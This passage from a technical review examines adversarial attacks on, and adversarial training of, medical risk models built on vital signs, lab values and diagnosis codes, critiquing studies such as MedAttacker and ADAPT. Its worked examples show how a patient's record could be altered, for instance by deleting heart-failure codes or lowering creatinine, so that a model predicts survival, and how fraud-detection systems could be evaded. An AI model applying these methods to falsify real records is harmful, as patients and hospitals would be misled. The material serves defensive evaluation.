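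Their attack combines a gradient-based search with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines the most successful changes. The altered records must obey 31 rules about how the features relate to one another. A rule might require, for example, that a patient's lowest heart rate of the day not exceed the highest. When the attack ignored these rules, many of its altered records were invalid and counted as failed attacks, and an ordinarily trained TabTransformer still identified 74.6% of the patients who died. This fell to 45.9% when the attack took the rules into account.

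The attack targets only patients who died, and its goal is to make the model predict survival. Robust accuracy is therefore the percentage of deaths that the model still predicts after the attack. The table gives this percentage before and after the attack for four of the networks. The synthetic patients come from TVAE, a variational autoencoder for tabular data.

| Network | Ordinary training | Ordinary training with synthetic patients | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with synthetic patients |
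|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 75.5 → 45.9 | 77.6 → 49.3 | 77.3 → 65.1 | 74.7 → 66.7 |
| RLN | 77.5 → 60.9 | 80.2 → 62.1 | 78.0 → 66.6 | 77.5 → 71.1 |
| STG | 77.6 → 63.8 | 75.9 → 62.1 | 62.6 → 45.2 | 67.7 → 59.8 |
| VIME | 72.3 → 50.3 | 72.6 → 50.6 | 72.1 → 52.1 | 72.1 → 61.8 |

The figures come from the paper's detailed results. Its summary gives 50.3% instead of 63.8% for STG with ordinary training.

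With ordinary training, the synthetic patients made little difference, and TVAE was one of the better methods. Augmentation lowered robust accuracy in 18 of the 23 combinations of these four networks with the six methods, excluding networks that stopped working. The largest improvement came from another generator, CTGAN, whose synthetic patients raised STG's robust accuracy from 63.8% to 71.2%, but mainly because the network predicted death more readily. Before the attack, it identified 87.8% of deaths, up from 77.6%, and more than four-fifths of its predictions of death were wrong. It was no better at resisting the attack, which made it miss about 18% of the deaths it had identified when trained without the synthetic patients and 19% when trained with them.

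Synthetic patients were more useful when used with adversarial training, raising robust accuracy in 15 of 22 working combinations. In all 22, they also reduced the share of correctly predicted deaths that the attack could hide. With TVAE, this share fell from 15% to 8% for RLN and from 28% to 14% for VIME. This may be because the search for harmful changes starts from a greater variety of patients. On unaltered records, the combined method had a slightly lower AUC than ordinary training alone, by 0.015 to 0.021.

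Adversarial training without synthetic patients helped TabTransformer a great deal, RLN somewhat and VIME only slightly. STG became worse, partly because it identified fewer deaths even before the attack.

The fifth network, TabNet, shows how robust accuracy can mislead. With several combinations of augmentation and training, it predicted death for every patient, so the attack could never make it predict survival for a patient who died. Its robust accuracy was therefore 100%, although its ordinary accuracy was 9%. Of the 70 combinations of network, augmentation and training on the intensive-care data, 15 produced a useless or nearly useless model.

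The best augmentation also varied between datasets. Across the benchmark, CutMix was often the best method to combine with adversarial training, but on the intensive-care data it lowered the robust accuracy of all four adversarially trained networks in the table. A hospital therefore can't rely on results from credit scoring or detecting fraudulent websites.

The experiment leaves out two kinds of attack that matter to hospitals. One is altering records to make patients look sicker, as the German transplant doctors did. The other is any attack on XGBoost, which had a higher AUC on the unaltered intensive-care records than any of the five networks.

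### Random changes as a cheaper defence

*Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification* (Han, 2025) reports much better results for augmentation without adversarial training. The experiments used the UCR archive, a general collection of 128 time-series datasets, and included no health records. Of the five augmentation methods, two add noise, two set random values or whole segments to zero, and one smooths the series.

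Each method alone made the classifier less accurate on unaltered data. Smoothing reduced accuracy from 82.3% to 81.3%, and setting segments to zero reduced it to 75.2%. Choosing a method at random each time reduced it to 62.1%. Han then trained six copies of the classifier, one with each method and one with none, and averaged their predictions, which raised accuracy to 83.9%. Under one standard attack, the averaged model classified 55.9% of the series correctly, compared with 53.8% for adversarial training and 43.7% for no defence. It was more accurate than adversarial training under five of the six attacks. It needed 29% as much computing time as adversarial training, but more than six times as much as training a single undefended classifier.

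Han compared the six models with a single adversarially trained one and didn't test an average of six ordinary models. Averaging several models usually raises accuracy by itself, so the comparison doesn't show that augmentation caused the improvement.

The defence also keeps making random changes to the input when the model is in use, and Han argues theoretically that these changes disrupt the gradients that attacks follow. That is a warning sign of gradient masking. An attacker who knows about the defence can average the gradients over many random versions of the input, as Athalye and colleagues did to defeat several randomised defences for images. Han did not test such an attack. Until someone tests one on clinical data, the saving in computing time is a weak reason to prefer this defence to adversarial training.

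### Adversarial samples for new patient groups

Adversarial samples can also serve as augmentation when nobody expects an attack. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Sample Enhanced Domain Adaptation*, used them to help models trained on one group of patients work on another. They divided MIMIC-III patients by sex and by age (under 60, and 60 or over). Their models were logistic regressions with 714 inputs, such as the average heart rate in the first quarter of a stay.

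In one study, researchers altered each training record in the direction that most increased the model's error, by at most 0.1 per input, and trained on the original and altered records together. A model trained only on men predicted deaths among women with an AUC of 0.799 without the altered records and 0.828 with them. The researchers then adapted models from one group to another by training them on data from the new group while keeping the weights close to those of the old model. Across three prediction tasks and four pairs of groups, altered records from the original group improved the adapted model in 11 of 12 cases. Adding altered records from the new group improved it further in nine.

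The gains may have little to do with attacks. In logistic regression, the most harmful change of up to ε per input has a simple effect on the loss:

$$L_{\text{worst}}=\ln\!\left(1+e^{-m+\varepsilon\sum_j|w_j|}\right)$$

Here m is the model's score for the correct outcome, and w_j is the weight of input j. Large weights increase this loss, so training on the altered records pushes the weights towards zero, much as LASSO does. Yu and colleagues also note this similarity, and found that the two methods gave similar weights. They removed the usual penalty on large weights from their ordinary models, which probably made those models easier to beat. For the comparison without adaptation, they report the best result from several settings for how much the altered records counted, which may exaggerate the benefit.

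Even if the gains are real, Yu and colleagues measured them on unaltered records from a different group of patients. They did not attack the finished models, so a higher AUC among women does not show that the model would withstand a falsified creatinine value.

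## Does adversarial training work on vital signs and laboratory values?

Adversarial training can make models of numerical patient data harder to fool, but few experiments have tested this on clinical records. The best evidence is still the intensive-care benchmark by Simonetto and colleagues, in which adversarial training helped three of four networks and made the fourth worse. Medical papers from 2026 that use the same terms offer weaker evidence than their titles suggest.

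### One round of training

In each round, the algorithm searches for the most harmful permitted version of each record in a small batch and then updates the model. For numerical inputs, the search can follow the gradient of the loss.

The cheapest search is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\bigr)$$

It moves every input by the full budget ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size α and recalculates the gradient after each one:

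$$x^{(t+1)}=\Pi\Bigl[x^{(t)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{(t)},y)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The projection Π moves any input that has left the budget back to the nearest permitted value. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), which compares five attacks on eleven tabular datasets, uses ten steps, each a tenth of the budget.

A model with two inputs shows the arithmetic. Suppose a logistic regression predicts death from creatinine (c) and systolic blood pressure (s), both measured in standard deviations from the average, with the score 1.2c − 0.8s − 0.5. A patient who died had c = 1.0 and s = −0.5. In a logistic model, the gradient for each input is the predicted risk minus the outcome, multiplied by the input's weight. That gives (0.75 − 1) × 1.2 = −0.30 for creatinine and (0.75 − 1) × (−0.8) = 0.20 for blood pressure. The attack therefore lowers creatinine and raises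 blood pressure. With a budget of 0.5, FGSM has this effect:

| | Original record | Altered record |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Systolic pressure | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| Score | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Predicted risk of death | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Loss | 0.29 | 0.64 |

PGD with steps of 0.2 would take creatinine to 0.8, 0.6 and then 0.4, and the projection would return it to 0.5. PGD ends at the same record as FGSM here because the gradient of a logistic model always points the same way. In a neural network, the gradient can change direction along the path, so FGSM's single large step may overshoot the most harmful record, while PGD can adjust its direction at each step to move towards it.

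The second half of the round updates the model on the altered record, with a learning rate of 0.1. Her blood pressure in that record is exactly average, so the blood-pressure weight stays at −0.80. Ordinary training on the original record would change it to −0.81, so the model would rely slightly more on blood pressure. The update on the altered record does raise the model's constant term, from −0.50 to −0.45, which increases the predicted risk for every patient. Ordinary training would raise the constant half as much. Training on altered records of survivors lowers the constant again.

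Training against ten-step projected gradient descent (PGD) takes roughly eleven times as long as ordinary training, because each batch needs ten extra gradient calculations. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs only one, which roughly doubles the time. But a network trained only against FGSM can learn to distort its gradients near the training records, so that single-step attacks fail while multi-step attacks still succeed. This is a form of gradient masking, and a test that uses only FGSM will miss it.

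TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, separates accuracy from stability:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Bigl[L(\theta,x_n,y_n)+\beta\max_{x'\in S(x_n)}D\bigl(f_\theta(x_n),f_\theta(x')\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the original record. In the second, D measures the difference between the predictions for the altered and original records, and β sets how much that difference counts. With β = 0, TRADES becomes ordinary training. For the patient above, D is 0.11, so the total loss is 0.39 with β = 1 and 0.93 with β = 6.

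TRADES searches for altered records without using the patient's outcome, which could be useful in medicine because some patients die unexpectedly after normal test results. PGD training makes such a patient's record look even healthier and still trains the model to predict death from it. TRADES only trains the model to make similar predictions for the original and altered records.

### Keeping altered records plausible

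The projection works on each input separately, so each measurement can have its own limit. The limit should reflect how much someone could plausibly change that entry, and for some inputs it should be zero. He et al. present as realistic an example that changes a loan applicant's age from 64 to 58.6, but a bank or hospital could easily check a person's age against an identity document.

Separate limits on each value don't ensure that the values agree. Suppose the invented patient had a blood pressure of 98/60. The usual approximation for mean arterial pressure is a third of the systolic value plus two-thirds of the diastolic value, which gives about 73. An attack that raises the systolic value to 110 must also raise the mean to about 77. An attack that falsifies creatinine must also change any liver score calculated from it.

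According to *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), only 28 of 53 studies took such relationships into account. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, build them into PGD in two ways. The first subtracts a penalty from the loss for each broken rule. If the rule is that systolic pressure must be at least as high as diastolic, the penalty could be the number of mmHg by which systolic falls short. The second is a repair step that recalculates any value determined by the others, such as the mean pressure above. The attack also halves its step size when progress stalls and starts from both the original record and a random point nearby.

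Before any attack, an ordinarily trained TabTransformer identified 75.5% of the patients who died in the WiDS intensive-care data. The CAPGD attack, whose altered records had to satisfy 30 rules, lowered that figure to 48.0%. LowProFool, an older attack, left it at 75.5%, and an earlier rule-aware version of PGD lowered it only to 75.2%. A hospital that had tried only the older attacks could have concluded that the model needed no defence.

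This search can still fail when the rules are stronger. On network-traffic data with 360 rules, CAPGD found no valid record that fooled any of the five networks. When Simonetto and colleagues combined it with a genetic algorithm, the accuracy of at least one network fell from over 96% to under 2%. *CaFA* (2025) describes earlier work in which researchers found few successful attacks under such rules and inferred that the rules themselves make models robust. The network-traffic result suggests that some of those searches were too weak. A weak search is a problem for training as well as testing, because the model then trains on records that are barely harmful.

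Flek, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Fundamental Relations via Adversarial Attacks on Input Parameter Correlations*, deliberately break the relationships between measurements. Their attack replaces some of a record's values with values drawn at random from the whole dataset, and tries up to 100 times to change the prediction. Each new value is realistic by itself, but the systolic pressure could end up below the diastolic. Training on these altered records is meant to teach the model how measurements normally vary together.

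One of their six tasks was predicting death in intensive care from MIMIC-IV. They altered only the 33 continuous inputs of the 153. After cutting the training set from 36,791 patients to 9,198, they doubled it with altered records and retrained the model. This modestly improved its AUC on unaltered records, though adding records from LowProFool worked better. They did not attack the retrained model, so the gain is little evidence of robustness. They also generated the altered records only once, which makes the method data augmentation rather than adversarial training. One risk is that a dying patient's vital signs could all be replaced with typical ones while the training record is still labelled as a death.

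When a record has gaps, the search should alter only the real measurements and then fill the gaps again. If the pipeline carries the last value forward, the gradient for the invented patient's creatinine at hour 0 is the sum of the gradients for all five cells that contain it. This correctly makes it a better target than a reading that appears in only one cell.

Rare outcomes can unbalance adversarial training. In the WiDS data, a batch of 100 patients contains about nine deaths. If the algorithm alters only the records of patients who died, it raises the constant term, as in the worked example, and there are no altered records of survivors to lower it again. The model may then seem robust because it predicts death too often, as TabNet did. With a small cohort, the model may also learn to resist changes to its training patients' records but not to those of new patients. Developers can check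 for this by attacking a separate validation set after each round.

### What the medical studies tested

*Adversarial Robust Federated Learning for Secure Mortality Risk Prediction* (2026) comes closest to the method described here. In federated learning, each hospital trains a common model on its own patients' records and shares only its updates to the model. The study divided MIMIC-III and eICU, another collection of intensive-care records, among simulated hospitals. Each hospital trained against worst-case changes to its own records, and the study's materials include a PGD script for creating these changes.

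The abstract reports better predictions and greater robustness but gives neither a perturbation budget nor a score under attack, so the result can't be compared with any other. The budget is especially important in a federated system because hospitals may scale their data separately. Training on altered patient records wouldn't stop a dishonest hospital from sending harmful updates to the shared model.

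In *Trustworthy AI for medical decisions*, Muhammad, Ghergherehchi and colleagues (2026) describe their models for Parkinson's disease as adversarially robust, but they never searched for changes to a patient's record that would fool the finished models. They list the lack of gradient-based attacks as a limitation. Using data on 1,084 people, they instead tested the effects of reversing 5% of the diagnoses in the training data and of adding an input that matched a sensitive characteristic, such as race or sex, 90% of the time.

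Even the effect of the reversed diagnoses is unclear. Muhammad and colleagues say this attack lowered a decision tree's accuracy from 81.5% to 71.1%. But in their table, both figures are labelled as results under attack, the first without a correction for racial bias and the second with it. On clean data, the correction alone lowered accuracy from 82.1% to 74.6%. If the table is right, the attack lowered accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points without the correction and 3.5 with it.

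The study's "adversarial debiasing" uses a second network to remove bias and is unrelated to adversarial training as a defence. It narrowed the racial gap in positive predictions from 9.4 to 3.5 percentage points and lowered accuracy from 76.3% to 74.9%. *Intra-Session recurrence in intradialytic hypotension prediction*, on drops in blood pressure during dialysis, also uses "adversarial training" in this sense.

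*Sex-Stratified Machine Learning for the Prediction of Post-COVID Condition* (Krivonosov, Pazukhina and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on a trained model but no adversarial training. The study followed 1,006 adults after hospital treatment for COVID-19 in Moscow and predicted which would have lasting symptoms. The best model, a graph neural network, had an average AUC of 0.589, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. FGSM with a budget of 0.1 lowered this to 0.503, and PGD with a budget of 0.3 lowered it to 0.536.

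PGD, with a budget of 0.3, should have done at least as much damage as FGSM, with a budget of 0.1, because the larger budget allows every change that the smaller one does. PGD could not use its whole budget, because 20 steps of 0.01 from the original record can move an input by at most 0.2. That is still twice the FGSM budget, which suggests that the search itself was failing. Chance may also have contributed, since an AUC near 0.5 has a standard error of roughly 0.026 with about 500 patients of each sex.

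Krivonosov and colleagues describe their changes to the inputs as imitating laboratory noise, but the model uses no laboratory values. Age is its only continuous input, and the others are smoking and existing illnesses, so changing high blood pressure from 1 to 0.9 has no clinical meaning. Their experiment shows that a weak model performed worse, but it gives no reason to expect adversarial training to succeed or fail.

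### Boosted trees

Boosted trees need a different search for adversarial changes because their predictions change in jumps. If a tree splits patients at a creatinine of 2.0, lowering a value from 2.4 to 2.1 has no effect, while lowering it from 2.1 to 1.9 sends the patient down the other branch. The gradient with respect to the input is zero on either side of the split, so FGSM and PGD can't use it to choose which way to change a value. (The "gradient" in gradient boosting is taken with respect to the model's predictions, not the patient's values.) Developers also can't adjust a split in small steps as they do a network's weights, but they can add new trees fitted to the altered records.

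Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, applied adversarial training to card fraud detection using LightGBM, a boosted-tree program. Their data contained about 34 million online payments, 1.2% of them fraudulent. They trained on the first ten weeks, validated on the next four and tested on the last six.

A fraudster can change a payment but can't directly change the summaries that the model calculates from it. If a card's spending in the past hour totals 1,200, including the current payment of 100, reducing that payment to 50 must reduce the total to 1,150. The algorithm therefore alters the original fields and carries each change through to the model's inputs, a step Melo and colleagues call attack propagation. When exact recalculation would take too long, the algorithm estimates the new values. The researchers dropped inputs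 that they could not estimate well.

Simulated attacks on health records need to change the recorded measurements and then recalculate the model's inputs, since one false heart rate can change a patient's average, highest and latest values at once. An attack that altered these three inputs separately might produce an average above the maximum, or miss the combined effect of a single false entry.

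Melo and colleagues interviewed fraud experts to set a cost for each change. Faking a location cost 4 points, changing the amount cost up to 26, and switching to a new card cost 49. All changes together could cost at most 100. The search tried a range of values for every field, kept the change that lowered the fraud score most, and repeated this within the budget. In each round, the algorithm altered 5% of the fraudulent payments in the training data, added trees until performance stopped improving, and attacked the new model. Altering a larger share made early progress faster, but robustness ended up similar and performance on unaltered data was lower.

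The undefended model lost about 30% of its performance under moderate attacks and did no better than guessing under the most aggressive ones. Adversarial training prevented these large losses but reduced performance on unaltered payments by 4% to 7%. The performance measure was the area under the curve at false-alarm rates of up to 1%, which suits a system that can investigate few alerts.

A model trained against attacks with a budget of up to 30 points, too few to change the card, resisted small attacks better than models trained with larger budgets. Training against an unrealistically powerful attacker can therefore weaken protection against the likely one. In a hospital, the points assigned to each change would depend on who can edit the entry and who checks it.

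This is the most useful example to follow for defending boosted trees on clinical data, but nobody appears to have repeated it on health records. The test attacks used the same general method as the training attacks, and a different method might find weaknesses that this one missed. Melo and colleagues also altered only fraudulent payments, making them look legitimate. A hospital worried about attacks that make patients look sicker would also have to alter the records of low-risk patients.

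### Preparing for drift instead of falsified records

A model can also fail because the link between records and outcomes changes over time. Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, apply worst-case training to this problem. Their method, ADAPT, first fits a separate regression model to each past year and to the current one. It then forms weighted mixtures of these models and keeps those that predict reasonably well for current patients left out of the fitting. Each remaining mixture represents a plausible future. Finally, ADAPT looks for the model that does best in the worst of these futures:

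$$\min_{\beta}\ \max_{\beta'\in C}\ \mathbb{E}_{\beta'}\bigl[\ell(\beta)-\ell(\beta_0)\bigr]$$

C is the set of plausible futures, β′ is one of them, and β₀ is the model fitted to current data alone. The bracketed difference is how much worse the new model β would do than β₀ if outcomes followed β′. An approximation reduces the problem to choosing the member of C closest to β₀, so ADAPT needs no repeated search.

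Xiong and colleagues used ADAPT to predict suicide attempts within a year among patients with mental health diagnoses. They trained the models at Mass General Brigham (412,943 patients) and tested them there and at Duke (235,097 patients). The inputs were mainly counts of diagnoses, drugs, procedures and tests over the previous year. The table gives average AUCs. In the last two columns, models trained on data from earlier years were tested on patients from 2020.

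| Method | Same year, Mass General Brigham | Same year, Duke | Older models, Mass General Brigham | Older models, Duke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 0.815 | 0.846 | 0.881 | 0.800 |
| All years pooled | 0.800 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.771 |
| TransGLM (borrows from similar years) | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.850 | 0.770 |
| Current year only | 0.763 | 0.799 | 0.829 | 0.758 |
| Maximin (worst case over all past years) | 0.730 | 0.749 | 0.808 | 0.730 |

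ADAPT's performance also declined more slowly than that of most of the alternatives. At Mass General Brigham, ADAPT models had lost 7.65% of their advantage over guessing after eight years, compared with 12.1% for pooled models and more than 17% for models trained on a single year. Maximin lost only 5.16%, but its advantage was smaller to begin with.

Much of ADAPT's gain probably comes from its use of older data. If the current-year model, β₀, predicts at least as well for the held-out patients as the best mixture of past models, the formula puts β₀ in C. The closest member of C is then β₀ itself, so ADAPT returns the current-year model unchanged. ADAPT's result differs from β₀ only when a mixture of past models predicts better, which is most likely when recent data are scarce. In Xiong and colleagues' simulations, ADAPT became more like the current-year model as the amount of current data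 grew.

The method's mathematics also covers only one kind of drift, in which the link between patients' records and the outcome changes but the mix of patients and records stays the same. A hospital that starts coding more illnesses or admitting older patients breaks this assumption. The results held up across the change from ICD-9 to ICD-10, but Xiong and colleagues had already grouped related codes from both systems, which removed some of the disruption for every method they compared. They acknowledge that an unprecedented event, such as a new pandemic, would need other measures.

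ADAPT changes how records relate to outcomes but leaves the records themselves unchanged. Adversarial training for falsified records instead alters the record while keeping the outcome fixed. Suppose an alcohol-related diagnosis has a weight of 0.5 in the suicide model. Drift might make that diagnosis a stronger warning sign for everyone. Deleting a patient's only such diagnosis lowers that one patient's score by 0.35 (0.5 × ln 2, because the model uses the logarithm of one plus the count), whichever training method produced the weight.

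ADAPT makes the weights steadier from year to year but not necessarily smaller, so a falsified entry can have as much effect as before. Maximin shrinks the weights, which would limit that effect, but it had the lowest AUC in every comparison.

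## Why is adversarial training hard on medical codes?

Adversarial training requires finding the most harmful permitted version of every record. A few gradient steps usually find a good approximation for vital signs and laboratory values. The search is slower and less reliable for medical codes, and the changes it finds can turn a record into an accurate description of a different patient. More computing power would help with the search but would not stop the changes from altering the record's meaning.

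### Trillions of candidates

In the standard case from the MedAttacker experiment (five substitutions among about 85 codes, with up to ten substitutes for each), the number of possible altered records is

$$\binom{85}{5}\times 10^5\approx 32.8\text{ million}\times 100{,}000\approx 3.3\text{ trillion}$$

A computer that scored a million records per second would need 38 days to check all the altered versions of one patient's record. Adversarial training would repeat this search for every patient in every round, so 10,000 patients and 20 rounds would require 200,000 searches, or about 21,000 years.

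Xu, He and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack and Adversarial Training*, measured how an attack's running time grows with the number of features it changes. They used intrusion-detection records with 20 features, each of which can take 1,103 values. One attack picks the most influential features and tries every combination of values for them. It took 38.5 seconds on average with one feature changed and 2,028 seconds with two. With three, it ran for more than ten hours.

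A greedy search takes much less computation. It finds the single change that raises the loss most, keeps it, and repeats. In the standard case, this requires 850 scores for the first substitution, 840 for the second, and 4,150 for all five. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the greedy version took 35 seconds for one change and 43 for five. But it missed some attacks, succeeding on 71% of records with two changes, compared with 81% for the exhaustive version. On gene sequences with five changes, the figures were 84% and 93%.

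Even 4,150 scores per record is far more than PGD's ten gradient calculations. Xu and colleagues add that search-based attacks handle one record at a time, whereas PGD alters a whole batch at once. The published attacks on coded histories also take shortcuts. MedAttacker learns by trial and error which positions to change, and SurvAttack, by Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues, works down a ranked list of edits.

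### When ranking the codes is enough

Codes are discrete, but that alone doesn't make the search hard. Suppose a logistic regression gives each record the score

$$s(x)=b+\sum_j w_jx_j$$

where xⱼ is 1 if code j is in the record and 0 if it isn't. Deleting a code lowers the score by wⱼ, and adding one raises it by wⱼ. For a patient who died, a change does harm if it lowers the score, so the harm from changing code j is

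$$h_j=w_j(2x_j-1)$$

If A is the set of codes that the attacker changes, the total fall in the score is

$$s(x)-s(x')=\sum_{j\in A}h_j$$

Each term is unaffected by the attacker's other changes. If A left out a code with a larger hⱼ than one it contained, swapping them would lower the score further. The worst k changes are therefore those with the largest hⱼ, leaving out any with negative hⱼ. The loss rises whenever the score falls, so these changes also maximise the loss. For a patient who survived, the signs are reversed.

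Here is the calculation for the invented patient's last visit, with made-up weights and b = −1.0. Metformin has a negative weight because doctors often avoid it in severe kidney disease, so a prescription suggests healthier kidneys.

| Code | In the record? | Weight | Possible change | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | Yes | 1.1 | Delete | 1.1 |
| Acute kidney failure | Yes | 0.9 | Delete | 0.9 |
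| Metformin | No | −0.4 | Add | 0.4 |
| Type 2 diabetes | Yes | 0.3 | Delete | 0.3 |
| High blood pressure | No | 0.2 | Add | −0.2 |

Her score is 1.3, which corresponds to a predicted risk of 0.79. With a budget of two changes, the attacker deletes the codes for heart failure and kidney failure, and the risk falls to 0.33. A third change, adding a code for metformin, lowers it to 0.25.

Substitutions work the same way in a model that counts how often each code occurs. The search finds the most harmful substitute at each position and then ranks the 85 positions. That takes 850 subtractions and a sort instead of 3.3 trillion score calculations.

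Ranking assumes that every change counts equally toward the attacker's limit. If changes have different point values, as in Melo and colleagues' points system for card fraud, the attacker has to choose the most harmful set of changes whose total stays within the limit. This is the knapsack problem, and *AdvCat* (Orsini, Bao and colleagues, 2022) describes attacks on categorical data as a version of it. The problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. However, if the score is linear and the point values are small whole numbers, dynamic programming finds the exact answer quickly.

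A hospital that uses logistic regression on codes could train against the true worst case with little extra computation. The worst case is harder to find for neural networks and boosted trees, because the effect of one code depends on the others.

### What interactions do to a greedy search

Suppose a record contains the codes for heart failure and furosemide, a drug often used to treat it. The table shows how far the score would fall in three models that use these codes differently.

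| How the model uses the two codes | Delete heart failure | Delete furosemide | Delete both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds their effects | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Raises the risk only if both are present | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Raises the risk if either is present | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Suppose also that deleting diabetes lowers the score by 0.3, deleting kidney failure lowers it by 0.2, and the budget is two deletions. In the model that needs both codes, simple ranking deletes heart failure and furosemide, which lowers the score by 2. A greedy search deletes one of them, after which the other no longer matters, so it deletes diabetes next and lowers the score by 2.3, the most possible. In the model that needs only one of the two codes, deleting either one alone has no effect, so the greedy search deletes diabetes and kidney failure. This lowers the score by only 0.5, whereas deleting heart failure and furosemide would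 lower it by 2.

Greedy search is dependable when changes have diminishing returns, a property called submodularity. Let g(S) be the most harm an attacker can do using changes from the set S. Then g is submodular if, for every S contained in a larger set T and every change a outside T,

$$g(S\cup\{a\})-g(S)\ \ge\ g(T\cup\{a\})-g(T)$$

In that case, a greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the greatest possible harm. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (2018) applied this theory to attacks on text. But earlier proofs covered only classifiers with non-negative parameters, which Orsini and colleagues call unrealistic. If a network took codes as zeros and ones and had no negative weights, adding a code could never lower the predicted risk, so metformin could not have the effect it has in the example.

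Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data*, extended the guarantee to classifiers that are only roughly submodular. They use the submodularity ratio, which compares the gains from making changes separately with the gain from making them together:

$$\gamma=\min_{S,A}\ \frac{\sum_{a\in A}\bigl[g(S\cup\{a\})-g(S)\bigr]}{g(S\cup A)-g(S)}$$

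Here A is any set of further changes up to a given size. A greedy search achieves at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the greatest possible harm. This bound is 63% for γ = 1, 39% for γ = 0.5 and 10% for γ = 0.1. In the model that needs only one of the two codes, the separate gains are 0 and the joint gain is 2, so γ is 0 and the bound is also 0.

Their main theorem sets a lower limit on γ for classifiers that are smooth enough, meaning their slope doesn't change too abruptly. The limit is lower for less smooth classifiers, and in a draft of *Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data*, it can also fall as the number of changes grows. Bao, Han and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding the Robustness Against Evasion Attack on Categorical Data*, likewise find that greedy search works for classifiers that meet a mild smoothness condition.

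The guarantee covers only how much harm the attack does, so greedy search can miss an attack that flips the prediction. If the best attack lowered a risk from 0.9 to 0.4, a greedy search with γ = 1 might lower it only to 0.58, which would not flip the prediction at a threshold of 0.5. A model whose output changes irregularly as codes change can also look robust only because greedy search fails on it.

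The full greedy algorithm also takes a lot of computation. It tests each new change together with every subset of the changes already chosen, which requires about 25,000 scores per patient in the standard case. Wang and colleagues therefore use the gradient to estimate each change's gain and test only the most promising ones, a method called orthogonal matching pursuit. Their experiments included coded health records, according to Ye and colleagues. The attributes the attack selected most often tended to be the ones the classifier was most sensitive to, although Wang and colleagues had no theoretical explanation for this.

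Other results on health records are mixed. FEAT, Bao and colleagues' attack based on the same theory, could use any code, and even a perfect search would have beaten it by only six percentage points. But LAVA missed harmful changes in the dementia data. A search good enough to show that a model is vulnerable may still be too weak to train it well.

### Steps that lead to no code

PGD needs inputs that it can change a little at a time. Most neural networks convert each code into an embedding, a list of numbers learned during training. PGD can change those numbers, but the changed embedding rarely corresponds to a real code.

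Suppose the embedding is a single number, with heart failure at 2.0 and its nearest neighbour, a code for heart muscle disease, at 1.0. The attack moves heart failure to 1.7, where the network predicts a lower risk. No code has the value 1.7, and rounding to the nearest code gives heart failure again, which undoes the attack. A larger step to 1.4 would round to heart muscle disease. But ordinary training included no values between the two codes, so the predicted risk at 1.0 may be higher than at 1.4, or even higher than at 2.0.

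Another option is to use the gradient only to decide which inputs to test. Xu and colleagues tried this on intrusion-detection records, with one change to each record. Choosing the features by gradient cut the time from about 35 seconds to two, but the success rate fell from 66% to 42%. Both versions then searched the possible values in the same way, so choosing by gradient must have selected the wrong features in many records.

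Developers can also train directly on the altered embeddings without rounding them. This can work for text, where words with similar meanings often have similar embeddings. On film reviews, a defence that trains on mixtures of permitted synonyms' embeddings did slightly better than Xu and colleagues' method, which does not assume that synonyms have similar embeddings.

Medical codes that are close together in an embedding may not have similar meanings. An embedding learned from codes that occur together could place heart failure close to furosemide, although the two aren't interchangeable, and far from a rarely used code for almost the same condition. Adversarial training on small changes to the embedding would then protect the model against substitutions that nobody can make, while missing some that people do make. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust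 Embeddings* (2023) proposes making the embeddings themselves robust.

### Edits that change the diagnosis

MedAttacker's same-category rule would allow an attack to replace the code for type 2 diabetes with the code for type 1, even though type 1 is a different disease that usually starts earlier in life and always requires insulin.

The original outcome is the right label for a falsified record, but it may be wrong for an identical record from a patient who really has type 1 diabetes. The model has to give both records the same prediction, and the best prediction depends on how common each kind of record is. The deleted heart-failure code in the first section raises the same problem.

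Suppose 1% of the records matching a description are falsified and come from patients with an 80% risk of death. The other 99% are genuine and come from patients with a 20% risk. The best single prediction for the whole group is 20.6% (0.01 × 80% + 0.99 × 20%). If adversarial training adds one altered record for every genuine one, the best prediction on the training data becomes 50%. The model would then greatly overestimate the risk of nearly every real patient who fits the description.

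Falsely added diagnoses cause the opposite error. SurvAttack added heart attack more often than any other diagnosis. A real heart attack can damage the kidneys by reducing their blood supply, so a model trained to ignore false heart attack diagnoses would underestimate the risk of kidney injury in patients who had had one.

A better search for adversarial edits can make this problem worse, because the edits that shift a prediction most are often the ones that matter most clinically. Developers can reduce the problem by allowing only substitutes that mean nearly the same thing, but what counts as nearly the same depends on what the model predicts. Replacing a low back pain code with one for a neck complaint probably matters little for a model that predicts heart failure, but it could matter a great deal for one that predicts spinal surgery.

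Adversarial training can reduce accuracy on unaltered data even when words are replaced only with close synonyms. Xu and colleagues allowed only synonym substitutions in film reviews. When they raised the training budget from its lowest to its highest setting, an LSTM's error on unaltered reviews rose from 16.1% to 18.4%, while the success rate of the exhaustive attack fell only from 41.3% to 37.8%. Few medical codes have true synonyms, so the loss of accuracy could be larger for health records.

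### Overfitting to the attacks in training

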